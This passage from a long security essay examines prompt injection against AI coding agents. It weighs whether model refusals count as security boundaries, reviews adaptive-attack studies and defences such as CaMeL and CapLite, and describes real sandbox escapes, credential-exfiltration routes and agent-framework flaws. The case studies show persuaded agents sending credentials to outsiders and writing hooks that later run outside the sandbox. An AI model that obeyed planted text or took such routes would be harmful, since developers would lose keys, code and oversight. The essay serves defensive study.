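| Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284 | 7.1 | Network | Passive |
| Amazon Q, CVE-2026-12958 | 8.5 | Local | Passive |
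| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | 9.3 | Network | None |

OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) and Cursor's record describe similar damage, and a malicious repository could reach a developer the same way in both cases. Cursor's score is higher because its scorer classified the attack as remote and didn't count the developer's "benign prompt" as interaction. Claude Code's score is lower mainly because the flaw exposed data but didn't let anyone change it.

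The US cybersecurity agency CISA assesses whether attackers could automate an exploit and adds its judgement to many vulnerability records. It answered no for the Copilot flaw and yes for Cursor's link flaw, though both exploits require the model to do what the attacker wants.

The wording of the Cursor records may explain the low complexity rating. They describe what "a malicious agent" could do, and CVE-2026-26268 adds in brackets that this means prompt injection. On this reading, the scorer assumes the attacker already controls the model and rates how well the harness contains it, so the score leaves out the difficulty of persuading the model. This approach suits a sandbox, which is meant to limit an agent that has gone wrong, and it gives a company a cautious score that doesn't depend on which model its staff use.

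Readers can't tell when a scorer has assumed that the model was already persuaded. A 9.3 based on that assumption doesn't mean the same as a 9.3 for a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit directly, yet a list sorted by score puts them side by side. Scorers can state the assumption in a CVE record, because each score can carry a label for the scenario it describes, and the CVE Program's pilot encourages AI companies to record attack conditions there. The Copilot record has a single score, labeled "GENERAL". A supplier could publish one score for a model that complies and another for the model it ships, but the second would require a tested refusal rate, and someone would have to revise that score whenever the model changed.

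## Is a refusal a security boundary?

The scorers who rated Cursor's flaws as if an attacker already controlled the agent did not count the model's refusals as protection. Microsoft faced a similar choice with Windows, which has some protections that the company commits to fixing and others that only make attacks harder. Microsoft's published criteria for which reported flaws get a security update are a useful starting point for deciding which kind of protection a refusal is.

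### What Microsoft undertakes to repair

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data at one level of trust and code and data at another, such as between the kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. Each boundary on Microsoft's list has a stated goal, such as preventing one user from reading another's data without authorisation. Microsoft intends to fix a flaw if it violates the goal of a boundary or of certain security features and is severe enough. By default, a component isn't a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one.

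Other protections are defence-in-depth features, which help against a threat but have known limits. Microsoft doesn't normally issue a security update when someone bypasses one. Examples include memory-layout randomisation and User Account Control, the Windows prompt for administrators to approve system-wide changes.

The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018) quotes a draft in which Microsoft asked whether a flaw violated "a promise made by a security boundary". The current version refers to a "goal or intent" and commits Microsoft to fixing a flaw only where that is commercially reasonable. This is weaker than a promise, but researchers can still hold the company to it.

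### Five tests

Microsoft's list doesn't include a way to judge a new kind of control, but an older source helps. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out design principles that security engineers still use. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They point out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Another principle is to keep the mechanism small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

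A protection mechanism must also protect itself. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer in which a hardware register limits the memory that a program can use. If any program could put any value in that register, there would be no protection.

Combined with Microsoft's criteria, these ideas suggest five tests:

- Is there a stated policy about who may do what?
- Does the control check every action that the policy covers?
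- Can the attacker's input change how the check works?
- Can someone reproduce a failure and fix it?
- Does the supplier undertake to fix it?

The table applies them to a refusal and five familiar controls. In the last column, the answers for Windows features follow Microsoft's list, and the answer for a person who clicks "approve" is based on User Account Control. The other answers are judgements, and some are debatable.

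| Control | Stated policy | Checks every action | Attacker can change the check | Failure can be reproduced and fixed | Supplier undertakes to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File permission | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes, within its scope | No, if nothing inside can switch it off | Yes | Yes, for Windows's AppContainer |
| Memory-layout randomisation | Yes | No, it only makes guessing harder | No | A leaked address, yes; a lucky guess, no | No |
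| Spam filter | Loose | Every message | Sometimes, if it learns from incoming mail | One kind of message at a time | Rarely |
| Person clicking "approve" | Loose | Only actions that cause a prompt | Yes, by misleading the person | Not reliably | No |
| Refusal | Loose | Only actions the model requests | Yes | One kind of wording at a time | No |

### Where a refusal falls short

A developer can look up who may write to a file, but not which tool calls a model will refuse in a particular project, even if the supplier describes in general terms what the model should decline.

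A refusal can also prevent only actions that go through the model. In CoreBreak, the harness ran forged tool calls without calling a model, so no model had a chance to refuse them. Even when the model does write the tool call, it has no foolproof way to tell whose request it is carrying out.

A model can correctly identify who gave an instruction and still do harm by following it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One of the steps sent cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a model trained to rank instructions by source would have had no reason to distrust it. Anthropic says that a human contractor given those instructions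 would have done the same.

The third test needs care, because every check reads something the attacker supplied. A file-permission check, for example, reads the name of the requested file. But the name can't change the list of people who have access to the file, whereas text in a model's context window can affect the model's judgement.

When a model fails to refuse, the failure can be easy to reproduce, as the 24 successes suggest. It is harder to fix, because training the model against one wording may not stop others from working. Anthropic says training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do, and concludes that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

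### Where familiar controls fall short

A file permission passes all five tests but may still not protect the developer. It separates one user of a computer from another, but a coding agent normally runs as the developer, so the permission doesn't stop a persuaded model from reading the developer's keys.

Sandboxes can leave gaps too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers. Someone outside the company reported that a planted file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through that approved address. The gap had a specific cause that Anthropic could remove, and it did so by checking that each request carried the session's own credential.

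Claude Code's sandbox has a different weakness, because a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection, or a tired developer's approval, can get a command run outside the sandbox. The sandbox's protection therefore depends partly on the judgement of the model and the developer.

Human approval has two parts, which fare differently on the tests. The first is the code that makes the harness show a prompt before a risky command, and vendors have issued CVEs when that code failed. The second is the developer's judgment in answering the prompt, which does not depend on code. Auto mode also has two parts, the code that sends an action to the classifier and the classifier's verdict. An ordinary refusal has only the second part, a judgment, because no code makes the model stop and consider whether to refuse.

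### The argument from adaptive attackers

The usual case against treating a refusal as a boundary can be set out in a few lines:

1. A security boundary must hold against an attacker who adapts to it.
2. Nobody has shown that refusals hold against such an attacker.
3. Therefore nobody should treat a refusal as a security boundary.

The first premise is too strong if "hold" means "never fail". Microsoft releases security updates every month, many of which fix failures in its boundaries. A more reasonable reading is that an attacker who knows the design can get through only by finding a defect, and that the boundary holds again once the supplier fixes it.

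The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second premise, because refusals might hold even if nobody has proved that they do. The argument must also presume that a control isn't a boundary until someone gives a good reason to think it is. Microsoft's default rule amounts to this presumption. Saltzer and Schroeder defend a similar one about access, because people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access but may not notice when it wrongly allows it.

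Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier tests had often used a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* instead used attackers that observed how the defence responded to each attempt and improved the next one. Some of these attackers were automated, and the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

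Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that reword or mark up the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks and is probably the closest of the 12 to an ordinary refusal, failed every time. The most resistant of the separate filters let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of scenarios used to compare people with an automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, in all of them.

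These results show that a low score on a fixed list is weak evidence of how well a model will resist a determined attacker. Other models' refusals may fail at different rates, since many of the defences tested were research prototypes, the models are now old, and the researchers deliberately ignored the resources an attack required.

### Replies since October 2025

A later paper, *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025), reports better results for IntentGuard, a defence that examines which instructions a model intends to follow, with large gains against adaptive attacks on two open models. This is some evidence against the second premise, though it depends on how hard the attackers tried. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, is unusually frank about this problem. The researchers ran an adaptive attack that made no progress in most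 configurations, but did not count this in their favour because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Other tests support Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences around a small open model, and concludes that fixed tests overestimate robustness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attempts. But it's easy to search a reply for a known secret, and much harder to write a check that recognises every harmful shell command.

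The most recent results are also the hardest to interpret. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports that attacks devised by people now rarely succeed against some leading models, but that an automated attacker did better. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, withstood the attacks in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% when the attacker had its full budget. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker tried to trigger only harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. The test therefore measures whether a model follows instructions from someone other than the user, and Gemini might have refused more often if the actions had looked harmful.

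Attackers may also find it hard to reuse an attack on a different model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks often failed to transfer between open models and leading commercial ones. This would hinder an attacker who practises on an open model, but they can usually buy access to the commercial one.

So the second premise still stands, although the newest models have made it less one-sided than it was in 2025. One objection is that the premise looks unfair to refusals. Nasr and colleagues write that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. If so, no amount of testing would qualify a refusal as a boundary.

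Engineers can read the code for a file permission and explain why a request from the wrong user fails, whatever the request contains, so they don't rely on testing alone. Nobody can yet give that kind of explanation for a model's refusal.

The design of code that checks an agent's tool calls makes it easier to defend as a security boundary than a refusal. It should still have to meet the same standard, and so far it has had few tests against adaptive attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers, who work for a security company, caution that they used one weak model and that their attack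 may have been poor. Progent also lets a language model write some of its rules. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 45.2% without it.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument for why the second premise may never change. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns against the comparison many security specialists make between the two attacks.

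He mainly argues that a database can keep a user's input apart from its commands, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer some instructions over others, or marking outside text as data, adds that separation to a technology that doesn't have it built in.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always carry some of this risk, and that developers should therefore make attacks less likely and limit the damage they can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use of a language model.

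The argument from how models work is suggestive but not conclusive. People receive instructions and information through the same senses, yet a careful accountant can read a fraudulent invoice without paying it. A model might likewise learn to tell instructions from information extremely reliably, even though nothing in its design guarantees it. David C allows for this when he writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. The lack of a guarantee is enough to support his case against calling a refusal a boundary, but it doesn't show that refusals will always fail often enough to matter.

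### No control is perfect

Someone who relies on refusals could reply that this standard is unfair. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and the CVE catalogue suggests this is still true. Meged's three rounds with Claude Code also showed that after one hole in a harness is fixed, an attacker may just find another. In practice, the difference between a flawed boundary and a good refusal may be smaller than the definitions suggest.

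A stronger version of the objection is that only the failure rate matters. Some respected controls work by probability. A long random password is real protection even though someone could guess it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to get past a control compared with the attacker's resources. They considered a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ (456,976) possibilities, adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

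A refusal could in principle qualify on the same grounds, and attack success rates have become impressively low. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. But the work needed to get past a refusal depends on what the attacker thinks of, whereas the work needed to guess a password follows from its length. Suppose an agent reads ten hostile documents a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, the developer can expect one successful attack in a century. If a skilled attacker has tuned the documents until they work three times in five, as one of Rehberger's attacks did, the developer can expect six a year, even though the agent uses the same model.

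A company that mostly expects crude, untargeted attacks could reasonably decide that the lower figure is an acceptable risk, without calling the refusal a security boundary. It would need to revisit that decision if it became an attractive target.

People also approve harmful actions. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, so an approval prompt isn't necessarily the safer option. The study shows that a model's judgement can be better than a tired person's, but Microsoft doesn't count a person's consent as a security boundary either.

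### Reducing risk and removing other controls

Much of the disagreement about refusals comes from treating two claims as one. One is that refusals reduce risk, which the hackerbot-claw campaign and the TicketOracle tests both support. The other is that a developer can remove other controls because the model refuses so often, which needs separate evidence about what those controls would have caught.

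Suppose planted text persuades a model in 1 of 100 attacks, and a sandbox stops 95% of the resulting actions. Then 1 attack in 2,000 succeeds. Without the sandbox, 1 in 100 would succeed, and attacks would have to persuade the model one-twentieth as often to make up for the loss. That improvement wouldn't stop exploits that don't involve the model.

Microsoft can leave a bypass of memory randomisation, a defence-in-depth feature, unfixed because the attacker normally needs another vulnerability as well. A developer who has switched off approval prompts and runs no sandbox has removed that second obstacle, and so relies on the model's refusal as a security boundary even though it isn't one.

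Removing a control can still be sensible when its replacement catches nearly everything it did. In Anthropic's study, replacing the testers' approval with the classifier would have lost little protection, at least against obviously dangerous commands. A sandbox can also justify fewer approval prompts, because it limits the damage if the model makes a mistake. Anthropic's study doesn't support dropping the sandbox because the model seems trustworthy. Willison agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

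## What protects a tool once the model has been persuaded?

A sandbox and several other controls can still stop an attack after the model has accepted the attacker's instructions. Even if the model makes any tool call the attacker wants, those calls must reach something valuable, such as a key or the project's code, and either change it or send it to the attacker. An attacker who wants lasting access must also leave behind something that runs later.

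### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox makes the operating system check every file a command opens and every computer it tries to contact, whatever text persuaded the model to run it. According to a post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog, commands in OpenAI's Codex can by default write only inside the project folder and have no network access. A persuaded model therefore can't change the developer's login settings elsewhere on the computer. It can still put malicious code into the project, and the developer may later run that code outside the sandbox.

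Narrower tools also limit the damage. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that the file-search command "find" can also run code on the files it matches. They suggest giving an agent a tool that only searches.

Limits on outgoing network traffic apply later, when the model tries to send something out. If commands can contact only approved addresses, the model can't upload a stolen file to the attacker's server or download more of the attacker's program from it. Data can still leave through an approved address that accepts data from the agent, like the download counters in CVE-2026-54316. An operator can approve particular pages instead of whole websites, but most useful services accept data somewhere.

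An operator can keep a credential out of the model's reach by storing it in a separate program that adds it to permitted requests. A persuaded model can still misuse the credential through that program, but it can't leak it for an attacker to use later. The credential should also allow only what the task needs, a principle called least privilege.

In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found that Gemini CLI's sandbox gave the agent's commands access to a folder containing the user's Google login token. A command could read the token, which would still work on another computer after the sandbox had closed. The researchers reported this to Google in January 2026 and say Google had not fixed it by 7 April, when they published.

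### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

CVE-2026-25725 let a command escape Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. The sandbox made a project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the session started. The file doesn't exist by default, and its folder was writable, so a sandboxed command could create the file and define a hook in it. The next time the developer started Claude Code in that project outside the sandbox, the harness ran the hook with the developer's full permissions.

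Sixteen days after Kalendarov and colleagues reported the flaw, Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. The researchers recommend protecting the location of every settings file, even if the file does not exist yet.

The researchers say they reproduced the same pattern in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their employer, Cymulate, sells simulations of these attacks that companies use to test their defences, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. But the CVE and the fix support their account of Claude Code.

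Programs that aren't part of the agent can cause the same problem. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, asked what happens when a program outside the sandbox reads the agent's output. For example, a code editor may load a project's task definitions, and Git may run a program named in a project's settings, which is how the Cursor flaw CVE-2026-26268 worked.

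A list of protected files would have to cover every such program the developer uses, and could easily miss one. It's safer to let the agent work on a copy of the project and check its changes before they reach the original, though someone has to do the checking.

Developers can connect Codex to tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra abilities. Vaughan's blog warns that these also run outside the sandbox, so a persuaded model may be able to use a tool server to do what the sandbox would block it from doing with a command.

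### Approval prompts that show the real target

An approval prompt can let the developer stop a persuaded model before it acts, provided the prompt describes the action correctly. In GhostApproval, some tools showed the developer the name of a link instead of the file it led to. The harness should find and display the final target itself instead of relying on the path or description the model supplied.

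An approval prompt can describe an action accurately without revealing the harm it will lead to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that adds a line of code requiring a malicious package, rather than installing the package itself. The developer approves what looks like an ordinary edit, and later installs the package because the program won't run without it.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

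The measures described so far let a persuaded model request an action and then limit the effect. Another approach is to design the agent so that outside text can't choose its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

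| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
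| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program passes outside text to a model without tools | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the earlier step, such as a database search, but not the wording of the answer |

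How much a fixed plan protects a tool depends on which actions the plan allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A plan that specified only "run a shell command" would rule out almost nothing.

The patterns are hard to apply to coding agents because programming involves reading so much outside text. In the paper's safest design, a model without tools reads third-party code and documentation and converts them into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The coding model sees only this list. An attack is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the conversion also removes the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

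Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such losses but don't measure how many tasks their designs would fail to complete. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs instead.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern and also records where each piece of data came from. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to summarise today's new issues and email the summary to Maria, whose address is in the request.

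1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the issues. It writes a short Python program that fetches the issues, gets a summary of them and emails it to Maria.

2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the issues to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The summary is untrusted because it came from the issues, while Maria's address is trusted because it came from the developer.

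4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares these labels with a policy. For example, a policy could forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

If an issue contains a request for a second email to a stranger, the program won't send it, even if the quarantined model is completely persuaded, because no issue can add a line to the program. But that model can still write a false summary, and Maria may act on it. If the program contains a choice, such as emailing someone else when an issue is urgent, planted text can also affect which option the program takes.

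### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, on AgentDojo, a set of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks that researchers can run with or without planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used five commercial models on AssetOpsBench, which tests the management of industrial equipment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports how switching on CaMeL's policy checks affects completed tasks.

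| Source | Models and tasks | Policy checks | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, AgentDojo | On | Fell from 59.4% to 24.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five commercial models, AssetOpsBench | Off | Fell by 21.6 points on average |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 only, AssetOpsBench | Off | Fell by 13.4 points on average |
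| Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo's banking tasks | On, compared with off | Halved |

The small models often failed to write a working program. Granite-4.2-8B, for example, produced no usable program in 68% of attempts. CaMeL then prompts the model to try again, which uses more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence.

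Stronger models write better programs, but they still have to commit to a program before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to this constraint. Sometimes only a tool's reply shows that another step is necessary, and a program that wasn't written to handle that reply can't add the step.

Debugging is often like this, since the next step depends on the last error message. Neither benchmark tests programming, so a coding agent could well lose more tasks than these figures suggest.

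The 13.4-point loss was measured without the policy checks, which restrict where data may go. It comes only from stopping planted text from adding actions. The banking result suggests that the policy checks could also cause a large loss, though it covers only one group of tasks.

### What CaMeL buys

In return, attacks on CaMeL almost never work. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against the undefended agents and 20 against CaMeL. The same small model was involved in 17 of those 20. CaMeL also cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5% in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues divided among several cooperating agents.

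GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in that test without CaMeL, so a developer who added CaMeL there would have lost completed tasks without blocking any more attacks. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that attackers who adapt would succeed more often. Better wording shouldn't help them against CaMeL in the same way, because the model that writes the program never reads the attacker's text.

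Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which doesn't require the model to write a program and uses fewer tokens than designs that do. Before reading outside data, the model lists any actions that will change something. Ordinary code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, which completed 28.1% of tasks using about 17,000 tokens each. The same attacks succeeded 676 times against Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the rules.

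CapLite must ask the user whenever a necessary detail appears only in outside data, such as the address of someone the user described but didn't name. It also doesn't check the text of messages, so an attacker could still manipulate the contents of an email to the right person.

### Gaps in the record of where data came from

CaMeL's labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policy checks off. They asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The second agent read the applicants' details from a database and returned them to the first, which passed a summary to the third to send.

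The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents treated it as data and ignored it. But the first agent sent the summary to the third in a message, and the third treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The Codex workflow that trusted its own AGENTS.md failed in much the same way. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels and had the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output. No attack then succeeded with any of the five models. These changes lowered the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

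Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap inside a single agent. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a customer's bank balance is below a certain amount. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens but leaves it marked as public if the program skips the change, even though the unchanged value reveals that the balance is at or above that amount. A later step can send an email that depends on the variable, and the policy check will allow it.

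They also found that CaMeL's retries can leak information. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Twenty answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million, such as a bank balance. The multi-agent version of CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak, but it still has the problem with skipped changes.

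Both are defects in the code around the model, and programmers can fix them. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that the language's tracking rules are sound. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

### Flaws in agent frameworks

The framework that stores conversations and moves data around the model can also make a successful injection more harmful. At Black Hat in August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. (Nexus Podcast, which interviewed Tal, reports "a dozen".) Their attacks worked even when the agent had no tools, because the framework has access to files and databases.

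The agent framework LangGraph saves checkpoints so that a conversation can resume later. According to Vaughan's blog, one flaw (CVE-2025-67644) let an attacker insert commands into the database query that looks up checkpoints. Another (CVE-2026-28277) let code hidden in a checkpoint run when LangGraph loaded it. A similar flaw in Microsoft's framework let an attacker inject text in one session and run code in another when a different user restored the checkpoint.

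Programmers have known about these kinds of mistakes for decades, but a developer may not think of a saved conversation as dangerous, because the framework wrote it. Callahan reports in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* that Google at first refused to call its flaw a bug. The flaw involved a hidden development assistant that accepted requests without a login and could write files that the framework later ran.

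A CVE search would probably miss most of the eleven flaws. Vaughan writes in the blog's headline that all of them have CVEs, but mentions only two in the text and lists three in the table. Updating the framework fixes the known flaws. Running the framework itself in a sandbox, with separate storage for each user, would limit the damage from flaws not yet found.

### Removing one capability at a time

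Suppose a public project runs an agent on a temporary machine whenever anyone opens an issue. The agent labels the issue and writes a reply. It can run shell commands, contact any website and read a token that allows changes to the project's code and issues. It also keeps notes in a folder that later runs read.

A stranger opens an issue whose text persuades the model completely. With all these capabilities, the model can send the stranger the token, and the stranger can then change the project's code from anywhere. The project's maintainers could remove the capabilities one by one:

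1. **Other websites.** If the machine can contact only the service that hosts the project, the model can't send the token to the stranger's server. It can still publish the token in its reply to the issue, or use the token to change the code itself.

2. **The token.** The maintainers move the token to a separate program that adds it to the agent's requests. The model can no longer reveal it, but can still ask that program for anything the token allows, including a malicious change to the code.

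3. **Permission to change code.** The maintainers replace the token with one that covers only labels and replies. The model can still mislabel every issue in the project, or post a reply in the project's name that tells users to install a fake security update. It can also publish any private file it finds on the machine.

4. **The shared folder.** If each run starts with an empty folder, the model can't leave instructions for the next run. It can still do everything else on the list during this one.

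5. **The shell.** Without it, the model can't search the machine for files or start programs. The fake security update is still possible, because posting a reply never required the shell.

6. **Free choice of output.** The model now returns one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code applies it to the issue that started the run. A persuaded model can choose the wrong label. The stranger could have achieved much the same by describing the problem misleadingly.

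A project that stopped after the first change would have gained very little, because data can leave through the public reply as easily as through the stranger's server. The third change probably adds the most protection for the least lost function, since an agent that sorts issues doesn't need to edit code.

Losing the shell and the ability to reply is harder to accept, because the agent needs a shell to try to reproduce a reported bug and replies to ask for missing details. The maintainers could restore limited replies by letting the model choose among ones they have written in advance, which is the action-selector pattern. The worst reply a persuaded model could then send would be an unhelpful one.

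A project could instead leave the agent unchanged and run it only on issues that maintainers open, so a stranger's issue would no longer start a run. But that protection would fail once a maintainer asked the agent to look at something a stranger wrote.
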